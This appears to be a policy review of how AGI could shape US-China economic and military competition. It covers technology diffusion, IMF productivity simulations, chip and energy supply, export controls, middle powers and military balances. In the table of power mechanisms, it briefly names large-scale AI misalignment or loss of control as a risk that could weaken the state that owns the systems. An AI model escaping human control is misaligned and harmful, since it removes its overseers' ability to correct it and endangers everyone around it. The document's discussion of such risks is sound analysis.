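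Comin and Mestieri mention several possible causes of the divergence in intensity but don't try to explain it. These include taxes, interest groups that block a technology, a lack of credit, and missing complements, such as roads for cars. For AI, the obvious complements are electricity and computing hardware. Their Western group includes Japan, and their other group puts China together with some of the world's poorest countries, so the average for that group is weak evidence about a rival with large industries and its own AI developers.

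Comin and Mestieri's results raise a question about Sytsma's equations. He draws only negative values for λz, so a deployment gap always shrinks if nothing else acts on it. Comin and Mestieri estimated one fixed intensity for each technology in each country, and this fitted the data fairly well. The closest equivalent in Sytsma's model would be a deployment head start (ξ) that never fades. With that head start, two economies would settle at a permanent gap as long as hardware was slack, even where his equations predict convergence.

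### What a country needs in order to use a general-purpose technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers one explanation for differences in use. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) put much more weight on how widely a country can apply a technology than an older school in international relations does. Their subject is military power, but they take the mechanism from economic history. The older school links the rise of great powers to leading sectors, new industries that one country dominates early and profits from before others can enter. On that view, being first with the most advanced AI is what counts.

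They start from the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has varied uses in many industries, and depends on changes in other technologies for its benefits. Electric motors are the standard example. Factories powered by steam had one central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing this engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came only after factories gave each machine its own motor, which meant rebuilding the whole system for distributing power.

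This kind of reorganisation takes decades and needs many people who understand the technology well enough to adapt it to local needs. Ding and Dafoe therefore stress the width of a country's knowledge base more than its depth. They cite evidence that the United States gained more productivity from computers than its industrial rivals did, and they attribute part of the difference to American universities, which adjusted better to the demand for computing skills. Russia is their example of depth without width. It pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

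Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between leaders and laggards, because private companies develop them and the fixed costs of using them are fairly low. Ding and Dafoe reply that laggards don't inevitably catch up, since buying a machine or copying one application is much easier than changing a whole economy. Cerutti and colleagues describe a case that favours the optimists. Kenya's mobile payment system, M-Pesa, spread quickly because it didn't need bank branches, and it gave many people financial services that banks had never offered them. But M-Pesa is only one application, so its success doesn't show that a country with few engineers could use AI throughout its economy.

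If Ding and Dafoe are right about AI, better technology would lead to wider use only slowly, which in Sytsma's model means a low ρ. A low ρ makes a deployment flywheel less likely and gives both sides more time. It also means the country with the best AI may not gain the most from it. A follower with more engineers, more experienced firms and a larger industrial base could have a higher income than the leader even if its models were always somewhat worse.

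The argument is harder to apply to AGI. In Ding and Dafoe's account, the scarce input is skilled people who can redesign factories, offices and supply chains around a new technology. AGI, as these studies define it, could do much of that work itself. A country short of engineers could run more AI engineers if it had the hardware, so computing capacity would matter more and the supply of skilled people less. But regulators would still have to approve a new plant, managers would have to trust the AI's design, and construction would take time. Ding and Dafoe's theory probably remains a good guide to the years before AGI and to tasks that depend on institutions or physical construction, but it's a weaker guide to work that AI agents could reorganise without much human help.

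### The IMF's simulation of unequal access and preparedness

Cerutti and colleagues put differences in adoption into a large model of the world economy, the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model. It covers several regions that trade with one another, with households that save, firms that invest and central banks that set interest rates. AI enters through total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. For each region, they calculate

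Productivity gain = (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access × benchmark gain

Exposure is the share of jobs in occupations that AI can affect strongly. Preparedness is an IMF index with four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Cerutti and colleagues set access to 1 for regions that can freely obtain chips, data and models, and to less than 1 for regions that can't.

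Their two baseline scenarios assume that every country has full access to AI. In the high scenario, AI raises American productivity by 4.3 per cent over ten years, and in the low one by 1.5 per cent. Both figures fall between other economists' pessimistic estimate of about 0.7 per cent and optimistic estimate of 6.8 per cent. World output rises by nearly 4 per cent in the high scenario and 1.3 per cent in the low one.

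| Region | Preparedness | Output gain after ten years, high scenario | Low scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, and Russia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
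| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

(Cerutti and colleagues give slightly higher American figures, 5.6 and 1.9 per cent, in their introduction.)

A third scenario halves the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China, to represent restricted access to AI technology. These countries' output gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. A fourth scenario removes the restrictions and raises each of these countries to the preparedness level of the best-prepared country in its group. In emerging Asia, for instance, the preparedness score rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The differences between regions shrink but don't disappear, because the poorer regions still have fewer jobs that AI can affect.

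All of these changes are small by the standards of the AGI debate. In the high scenario, American output rises by about 1.8 per cent relative to China's over a decade, or by 5.4 per cent if China gains nothing from AI. By contrast, the leader in Sytsma's stable-gap economy is already 65 per cent richer than the follower after a head start of six months. Cerutti and colleagues model generative AI that lowers the cost of some tasks, not AGI. They consider the yearly productivity gain in their high scenario comparable to information technology's contribution to American growth between 1995 and 2006.

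The IMF model also cannot produce a runaway lead, because Cerutti and colleagues fix the size of each region's productivity gain in advance and assume that wider use of AI doesn't improve the technology (in Sytsma's terms, β is zero). The small gaps in their results are therefore not evidence against Sytsma's feedback loops, which the model leaves out. They also warn that their assumptions about adoption may not capture how its speed varies between sectors and regions, and that the model ignores the managerial difficulties that often determine how a firm uses AI.

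Their inputs still help explain why China gains less than the United States. In a calculation from their figures that weights each sector by its share of output, exposure accounts for about 70 per cent of the difference between the two countries' productivity gains, and preparedness accounts for the rest. China is less exposed because it has more manufacturing and, within every sector, fewer of the jobs that current AI can affect. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that factory robots may gain more from AI than this measure suggests. If AI could do factory work as well as office work, most of China's disadvantage in the model would disappear.

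The preparedness gap also looks less serious when its components are compared. China scores 0.64 and the United States 0.77, but they score the same on digital infrastructure. More than half of the difference comes from regulation and ethics, where China scores 0.15 and the United States 0.22. Clear and adaptable laws may well encourage private firms to adopt AI, but they are less relevant to how fast a government could deploy AI in its own agencies or in companies it controls.

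Cerutti and colleagues assume China has full access to AI technology in every scenario, including the one with restrictions. They therefore don't estimate how much export controls on chips would harm China, although the access term in their equation could represent such controls.

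## Chips, energy and investment

AGI would run on physical equipment, so a country's use of it would depend on how many chips it could obtain and power. In Sytsma's model, a shortage of hardware affects the leader in two opposite ways. When the leader's firms want to use AI more widely than its hardware lead allows, the shortage slows them down. If the deployment gap is 0.5 and the hardware gap is 0.25, a τ of 0.4 takes 0.1 a year off the growth of the deployment gap. But the follower needs hardware too, and the richer country can buy more of it, so the shortage also protects the leader. Sytsma calls this protection a moat.

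### One turn of the reinvestment loop

The example below uses the coefficients of the stable-gap economy with binding hardware, except that μ, the effect of income on hardware, is 0.1 instead of 0.05. The leader starts with 28 per cent better technology (a log gap of 0.25) and 28 per cent more hardware per head (also 0.25), which makes it 65 per cent richer (a log gap of 0.5).

| Step during the first year | Calculation | Change in the log gap |
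|---|---|---|
| Higher income buys the leader more hardware | 0.1 × 0.5 | +0.05 |
| The follower builds hardware and finds suppliers | −0.15 × 0.25 | −0.0375 |
| Wider use of AI improves the leader's technology | 0.2 × 0.25 | +0.05 |
| The follower imitates that technology | −0.15 × 0.25 | −0.0375 |
| Income gap, total | | +0.025 |

After a year the leader is 69 per cent richer, and the next turn of the loop starts from slightly larger gaps. The log gaps grow by 5 per cent a year, so after 20 years the leader is almost four times as rich as the follower. With μ at 0.05, the leader's extra income adds only 0.025 to the hardware gap in the first year, less than the follower's construction removes, and the lead slowly shrinks. (These figures are worked out from the model's equations and are not Sytsma's own.)

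### Spending and construction times

Sytsma sets μ between 0.003 and 0.1, which he equates with spending 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. He bases the low end on cloud infrastructure spending of about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4 per cent of world output. The high end represents a wartime mobilisation, and he compares it with total spending by American state and local governments.

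Spending is already well above the low end. In May 2026, Epoch AI described capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year, about 1 per cent of world output. Most of the visible money is American. An unsigned dashboard, *US vs China*, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures probably exaggerate the difference because they leave out state funding. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research on national AI capacity, includes an estimate that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

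However, a share of GDP is a poor substitute for μ, because the growth of a country's hardware depends on how much it buys relative to how much it already has. Suppose one country's GDP is 10 per cent larger than another's. Each owns AI hardware worth 2 per cent of the poorer country's GDP, and each spends 1 per cent of its own GDP on more. Before any of it wears out, the poorer country's stock grows by 50 per cent in a year and the richer country's by 55 per cent. An income gap of about 0.1 has added 0.05 to the growth of the hardware gap, so μ is about 0.5. Sytsma's conversion would give 0.01, which would be right only if the hardware were worth a whole year's GDP.

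The same arithmetic also makes a hardware gap shrink faster when incomes are equal, because equal spending adds proportionally less to the larger stock. In the model, λh becomes more negative by the same 0.5. With both changes, the lead of the stable-gap economy with binding hardware doubles about every four years instead of shrinking. The effect would weaken over time, since μ falls as the stock of hardware grows relative to GDP. But in the early years, while that stock is still small relative to the economy, Sytsma's range probably understates the reinvestment loop.

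He bases his range for λh, which would halve a hardware gap in 1.9 to 6.9 years, on construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. But construction times show only how soon new capacity can open, not whether the follower will build more than the leader or can buy the machines it needs.

Epoch AI studied whether Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can catch up with the American company Nvidia. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips that figure could fall to about 1 per cent in 2028. By contrast, at the slowest catch-up rate (λh) in Sytsma's range, a 25-fold gap would shrink to 14-fold in two years if nothing else affected it. Nvidia's growth also affects the gap, so Epoch AI's forecast doesn't measure λh. But Sytsma's values for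 λh are all negative, so his simulations leave out a follower whose access to equipment gets worse.

### National shares of computing power

Researchers usually measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, that would have the same processing power. Estimates of China's share vary, partly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI has counted chips by owner and, separately, by the country where they ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* converts the ownership data into the electrical power the chips use.

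| What is counted | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
| AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Computing power available to China, including rented and smuggled chips | About 12.5% |
| Electrical power used by Chinese-owned AI chips | About 11% |

All these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing power as a lower bound.

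The United States has a much larger share of AI computing power on any count. About 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone there, according to Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, although Epoch AI's data don't cover every owner.

The United States has 72 per cent of AI computing power and China has 10 per cent. With a quarter of China's population, the United States has about 30 times as much per head. The largest hardware head start in Sytsma's simulations gives the leader about seven times as much after two years, before feedback. His simulations therefore start from a much more even position than the two countries are in.

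The size of this gap also affects which loop would operate. The model's hardware rule only compares gaps, so the United States could use 20 times as much AI per head as China and its hardware would still count as slack. The condition for the deployment flywheel would then apply. In reality, American companies already have trouble building enough data centres at home.

### Chips, electricity and factories

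Sytsma combines chips, data centres and energy in one variable and lists this among the model's limitations. Suppose country A has enough chips for 100 units of AI work but enough electricity for only 80, while country B has chips for 10 units and electricity for 50. A can run 80 units and B 10. New power stations would let A run up to 20 more units but wouldn't help B, and new chips would help only B. A model that records hardware as a ratio of 8 to 1 can't show which investment would change the balance.

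The United States looks more like A and China more like B. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* describes hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as a growing Chinese one. China needs some of its extra electricity to make up for weaker chips. If the 5 and 11 per cent in the table refer to the same chips, Chinese-owned chips do less than half as much computing per unit of electricity as the world average.

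Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what China can build with its own chip designs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, its power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double and its computing capacity to grow by about three quarters by early 2028.

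More electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the gap in computing power is wider, with Huawei's output equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which puts Huawei's production at 1 to 2 per cent of America's.

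Lithography and high-bandwidth memory hold Chinese chipmaking back most. Lithography prints circuits on silicon. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese company TSMC. High-bandwidth memory supplies the processor with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives a 99-fold lead, which is the basis for the forecast of 1 per cent.

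On paper, Nvidia's B300 has about 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at the price Epoch AI assumes for the Huawei chip. But the two may be equally good value for tasks that depend on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's better software would favour the American chip in both cases.

The American lead also depends heavily on other countries. According to Stanford HAI, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The memory in those chips comes largely from South Korea. Asia supplies 65 per cent of the world's AI-related exports, and China is the largest exporter with 18 per cent, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade in The Asset. China also controls many of the raw materials for chips, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT, *Weekly Review 34/2026*, 2026).

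| Bottleneck | Who it favours in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private investment and AI revenue | United States |
| Chip design | United States |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan, and the United States while it has access |
| Lithography machines and advanced memory | The Netherlands and South Korea, with American influence over sales to China |
| Electricity | China |
| Raw materials and the manufacture of other AI-related goods | China |

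Epoch AI traced chips through the industries that use them and estimates that China's economy, despite its manufacturing strength, is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's. A war over Taiwan could therefore hurt China's economy more than America's, while also cutting off most of America's new AI chips.

### Export controls in late 2026

The United States first imposed broad restrictions on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It has since relaxed some and strengthened others, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. In late 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not its best. Nvidia needs a licence for these sales, and the Commerce Department decides case by case. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the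 amount shipped to American users.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US administration approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. If each chip has about the processing power of an H200, together they would provide about as much as Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. Some of the approved chips may not reach China.

Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. Under the new rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation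 systems for shops and social media, and it adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets 24 per cent of its AI computing power through remote access and another 22 per cent through smuggling, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If the United States closed both routes, China would lose 46 per cent of its capacity, and the American lead would grow by a factor of 1.85. In Sytsma's terms, this would add 0.6 to the log hardware gap, more than twice as much as a six-month head start in the middle of his range.

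The actual effect will almost certainly be smaller. Alibaba and ByteDance use rented chips for ordinary business as well as for building advanced models, so officials will have to distinguish between the two uses. The Commerce Department had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026. Mint also reports that people in the industry expect some small data-centre companies to respond by smuggling their chips into China.

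Opinions differ on whether the controls help the United States in the long run. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping them, and estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The estimate is plausible, since three million H200s equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate.

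The opposing argument is that scarcity makes Chinese companies more inventive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the restrictions to faster Chinese chip production and to efficient open models, and suggests that China could end up at the centre of AI development. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to its shortage of computing power and capital, and partly to government priorities.

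The timing alone can't show how much the controls caused. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) notes that the Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a top priority for many years, so it would probably have built up the industry anyway. Both sides could also be right, because controls may widen the hardware gap now while giving Chinese developers a reason to narrow the technology gap. In Sytsma's model, the outcome would depend on which effect was larger.

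### States outside the two blocs

In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) of RAND reject the idea that AI will help more countries become independent powers. They argue that middle powers may fall further behind the United States and China, even though these states expect more influence in a less American-dominated world. They describe the layers of capability that a state needs to turn AI into national power as a "geopolitical AI stack". Chorev explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that no emerging power has the full combination of chips, computing capacity, capital, talent and energy needed to develop frontier AI.

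Forecasts of computing capacity support this view. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of the world's total, Europe 5 per cent, and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent, which leaves 69 per cent for the United States. Even combined, the others would have less than half the capacity of the United States.

Ahmed and Chorev apply the same reasoning to the leaders in AI, the United States and China. They expect both to struggle to turn an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance, because both will still need other countries' resources and because adopting AI will strain their own societies. They advise states to build strong national capacity and to cooperate, since no state can escape dependence altogether.

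Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more hopeful about what a middle power can do with a strong position in one layer of the supply chain. A country with an existing industrial strength can concentrate its resources on a single layer, such as advanced components or specialised chip fabrication. If it becomes indispensable there, it gains leverage over countries far ahead of it in AI. On this view, lacking some inputs matters less, because the United States lacks some too.

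Computing capacity is growing so fast that even a country with most of the world's chips depends on its suppliers every year. This kind of leverage is therefore stronger than a count of existing chips suggests. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If a country expected to grow at that rate but received no new chips, it would have about 30 per cent of its expected capacity after one year and 9 per cent after two.

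But a supplier may be unable to use its leverage freely. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that China can't yet replace, and by withholding the most advanced ones it has shown that one company in a middle power can hold back a much larger country. The restriction also follows American policy, though, so it is weak evidence that the Netherlands could use the machines to pressure Washington. Taiwan has even more leverage over American AI through TSMC, but it relies on American military support.

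Countries that host data centres have a weaker position, because the value of those centres depends on chips that someone else controls. Companies have spent more than $30 billion on data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, many of them for Chinese customers, and the November rule gave Washington a say over which customers those centres could serve. A day after the rule took effect, a Dubai-based operator abandoned a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Energy-rich Gulf states also face the risk of physical attack. Tech Policy Press reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026.

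Some middle powers may settle for a more modest goal than leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises them to keep enough capacity of their own to choose between the two leaders, without trying to match them or cutting themselves off from useful partners. That choice could be hard to preserve. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* considers a future in which great powers trade access to AI for resources or manufacturing, on condition that the buyer deals with only one side. Such agreements would bring the world closer to the two blocs in Sytsma's model, and the leader's hardware would then depend partly on which suppliers had joined its bloc.

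## How an AI lead becomes military and political power

Chips and trade agreements help determine how large an income gap becomes, but an income gap doesn't by itself give a state power over a rival. Sytsma leaves open whether and how a decisive economic advantage becomes political or military dominance. He thinks this depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice as well as economics. He also says that such an advantage doesn't imply that the leader can compel other states by force.

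To turn extra income into power, a government must collect part of it, spend that on forces or other instruments, and use them against a rival that is also preparing. Much of the advantage can be lost in the process. Suppose the leader's GDP is ten times the follower's, but the leader spends 2 per cent of it on defence and the follower spends 4 per cent. If higher wages and prices also make equivalent forces twice as expensive for the leader, its real military spending is only two and a half times the follower's.

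Technology can also give states power that money alone could not buy. A paper on international security published by OpenAI cites the historian Daniel Headrick, who showed how steamships and quinine extended the military reach of European states. Quinine treats malaria, an obstacle that had kept European armies out of much of the tropics. The military value of AGI would similarly depend on which obstacles it removed.

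### Five ways to gain or lose power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from CNAS.

| Mechanism | How a state could gain | How a state could gain little, or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | More income to tax, and more factories to convert to arms production in a war | Voters want the money spent at home, or trade spreads the gains |
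| Influence over the global information environment | People in other countries get their news and advice from its AI | Other governments restrict foreign AI, or users stop trusting it |
| New military capabilities | Better weapons, planning and cyber operations | The rival copies them or finds a countermeasure |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | An accident weakens the rival | An accident happens at home or harms everyone |
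| Downstream political effects | Prosperity increases public support for an active foreign policy | Mass unemployment keeps the government occupied at home |

Sytsma's model covers only the first row. The fourth row is the clearest case in which an AI lead could weaken a state, because the state with the most capable systems may also lose the most if it can't control them.

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance. The AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, if a navy already has a simple program that finds 95 per cent of enemy ships in satellite images, an AGI that finds 97 per cent at 50 times the cost adds little to the navy's power. CNAS expects that turning AGI into power will sometimes be unworkable.

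Influence over information also depends on whether other countries accept it. China's armed forces are interested in using advanced AI for what they call cognitive domain warfare, including realistic fake videos and messages tailored to particular audiences, according to RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025). CNAS advises Washington to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy and doesn't unnecessarily limit their choices. A superpower that demanded exclusive loyalty in return for its AI might gain fewer partners than one with slightly worse systems and easier terms.

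### Wonder weapons

Mitre and Predd describe five hard national security problems that AGI could create: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities that act independently, and instability. The first two are different military routes from an AI lead to dominance. A wonder weapon would suddenly disable a rival's defences, while a systemic shift would build up as one side used AI better or had a larger economy to pay for its forces.

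RAND's two examples of a wonder weapon are a missile defence that cancels out a rival's nuclear deterrent and a cyber capability that completely disrupts a country's critical infrastructure. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent in the field. Such a model could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence without the country's GDP growing first.

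The same million programmers could also repair software, so the outcome would depend on who used them first and how quickly defenders could install the repairs. A government could patch its own servers within days, but a power station might run for years on equipment that is hard to update. An attacker with an early lead would therefore have a temporary opportunity. To turn it into dominance, the attacker would need to use that time to do something the victim could not reverse after restoring its systems.

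*The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, makes the strongest case for both routes. It predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Hacking could then cripple much of an adversary's military, and economic growth of tens of per cent a year would leave slower economies far behind. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects strong AI to disrupt war immediately and totally.

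Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* presents the opposing view. It treats smarter decisions and faster decisions as separate advantages, and argues that military and political realities limit both. Speed may matter less when moving forces takes most of the time. If a commander takes a day to decide and the ships take fourteen days to arrive, an instant decision shortens the operation from fifteen days to fourteen. In missile defence or cyber operations, where an engagement may last minutes or less, an instant decision could decide the outcome.

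### How long a larger budget takes to change the balance

A richer country can also build up its forces gradually, but it begins with the ships, aircraft and vehicles it already has. Each year's stock of equipment equals last year's stock, minus what the armed forces retire, plus what they buy:

Next year's stock = (1 − retirement rate) × this year's stock + new equipment

In this example, two countries have the same GDP and the same stock of military equipment. Each spends 3 per cent of GDP on defence, including 1 per cent of GDP on new equipment, and retires 5 per cent of its stock a year. Both economies have grown by 2 per cent a year for a long time, so their stocks have also grown at that rate. One country, the leader, then starts to grow faster, while the other, the follower, continues at 2 per cent. All these inputs are assumptions.

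| Leader's annual growth | Budget ratio after 10 years | Equipment ratio after 10 years | Years until budget is double | Years until equipment is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 19 | 30 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.25 | 9 | 18 |
| 28% | 9.7 | 2.4 | 3 | 9 |

The growth rate of 5.8 per cent is the follower's 2 per cent plus the 3.8 percentage points that RAND estimates AI agents would add. If the leader grew at 28 per cent a year instead, its income would be nearly a hundred times the follower's after 20 years. Even at that rate, its stock of equipment would take nine years to reach twice the follower's.

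The follower can also respond. If the leader grows at 10 per cent and the follower immediately raises equipment spending from 1 to 2 per cent of its GDP, the follower will have the larger equipment stock for about 15 years. This would raise its total defence spending only from 3 to 4 per cent of GDP. Such a response is far more affordable against moderate growth than explosive growth, since at 28 per cent the leader overtakes within seven years.

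The example counts old equipment at its full value. If AI made existing weapons obsolete, a large inherited stock would offer less protection. If both countries retired 20 per cent of their equipment a year, the leader growing at 10 per cent would have twice the follower's stock after about 13 years instead of 18. So new weapons could speed up the slow route even if they were not decisive on their own. AI-run factories might also cut the price of arms, which the example holds fixed.

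### Which military balances AI could shift

In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND study four competitions that recur in most kinds of warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They call their assessment preliminary because research on how AI will change fighting is still at an early stage.

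Their example for quantity and quality sets 300 excellent autonomous fighter jets against 950 cheaper drones. Each jet can destroy nine drones for every jet lost, yet the drones win, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. The result comes from a mathematical model dating from the First World War. Its standard form, Lanchester's square law, can be checked by hand:

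Fighting strength = quality × (number)²

A force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units that the enemy must destroy. If each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, 300 jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and 950 drones have a strength of 1 × 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. By this rule, a ninefold advantage in quality makes up for only a threefold disadvantage in numbers, so a jet of that quality is worth buying only if it costs less than three times as much as a drone.

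The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If the jets could force a series of one-on-one duels, strength would equal quality times number, and the jets would win with a strength of 2,700 to the drones' 950. They might also do better by firing from beyond the drones' range. So the example is good evidence that numbers can defeat quality, but not that they always will.

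If AI makes cheap, unpiloted weapons effective, it will favour countries that can manufacture them in large numbers. China's industrial base would then be a major military asset, even if American AI models remained better. A country that led in AI and whose economy had grown several times larger could afford both quantity and quality, but it would have to build the factories first.

Burdette and his colleagues advise the United States to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Deception matters because AI can help one side search sensor data and help the other produce false signals. Suppose a search system identifies 95 per cent of real missile launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of decoys for launchers. Among 100 launchers and 1,900 decoys, it would flag 95 of each, so half of the attacker's targets would be decoys.

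Mission command gives local commanders an aim and lets them decide how to achieve it. This helps a force keep fighting after an enemy cuts its communications, which would disconnect a central AI system from all the units it directs. An army whose leaders distrust junior officers may find mission command much harder to copy than a drone. Cyber resilience likewise helps a force survive successful attacks as well as prevent them.

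### Why the inventor may not gain most

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain such differences. In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial and organisational requirements. The financial requirement is based on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational requirement is how much an armed force must change its training, structure and idea of its main task.

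Rich, established powers tend to benefit from innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits. If an innovation is cheap but requires deep organisational change, it can favour newer or more flexible forces, because established ones have more careers and traditions to protect. When an innovation is expensive and also requires deep change, few states can adopt it, and those that do keep their advantage for longer. The others may look for allies or a countermeasure instead.

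Aircraft carriers are one of Horowitz's main cases. Britain pioneered them around the end of the First World War and had much of the industry they required, but the Royal Navy long treated them mainly as support for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies developed carriers into an independent striking force, and by the Second World War both were ahead of Britain in carrier warfare.

Frontier AI is very expensive to develop, but using a finished model may be cheap, especially if companies sell or publish it. The organisational requirement could then matter more than the financial one. In Sytsma's terms, a military follower could have worse technology but lead in deployment. Horowitz's theory concerns how armed forces organise themselves, while Ding and Dafoe make a related point about skills across the whole economy.

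CSET bases a similar argument on the work of Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Pentagon's office for comparing long-term military strength. Marshall held that technology makes a military revolution possible, but the revolution happens only when forces develop new ways of operating and often new organisations. CSET concludes that without such changes, AI could have a limited effect on warfare even as its applications become more sophisticated. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, also find that the balance of risks and opportunities depends on how quickly and effectively states adapt.

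China's People's Liberation Army has made this adaptation an official aim. RAND (2026) examined the army's publications and statements up to mid-2025 and found that AI is central to "intelligentization", a top priority of Xi Jinping. The programme supports China's goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. These documents show what Chinese leaders want but are much weaker evidence of whether officers will accept the necessary changes.

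AGI could weaken Horowitz's theory by designing new tactics, training programmes and supply systems itself, but someone would still have to approve them. A navy that must retire its favourite ships to pay for drones may resist even very good advice, and the government may not overrule it until after a defeat, or at least a convincing military exercise.

### Could AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to turning an economic or military lead into dominance. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. When two states both have this capability, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first, which is called mutually assured destruction.

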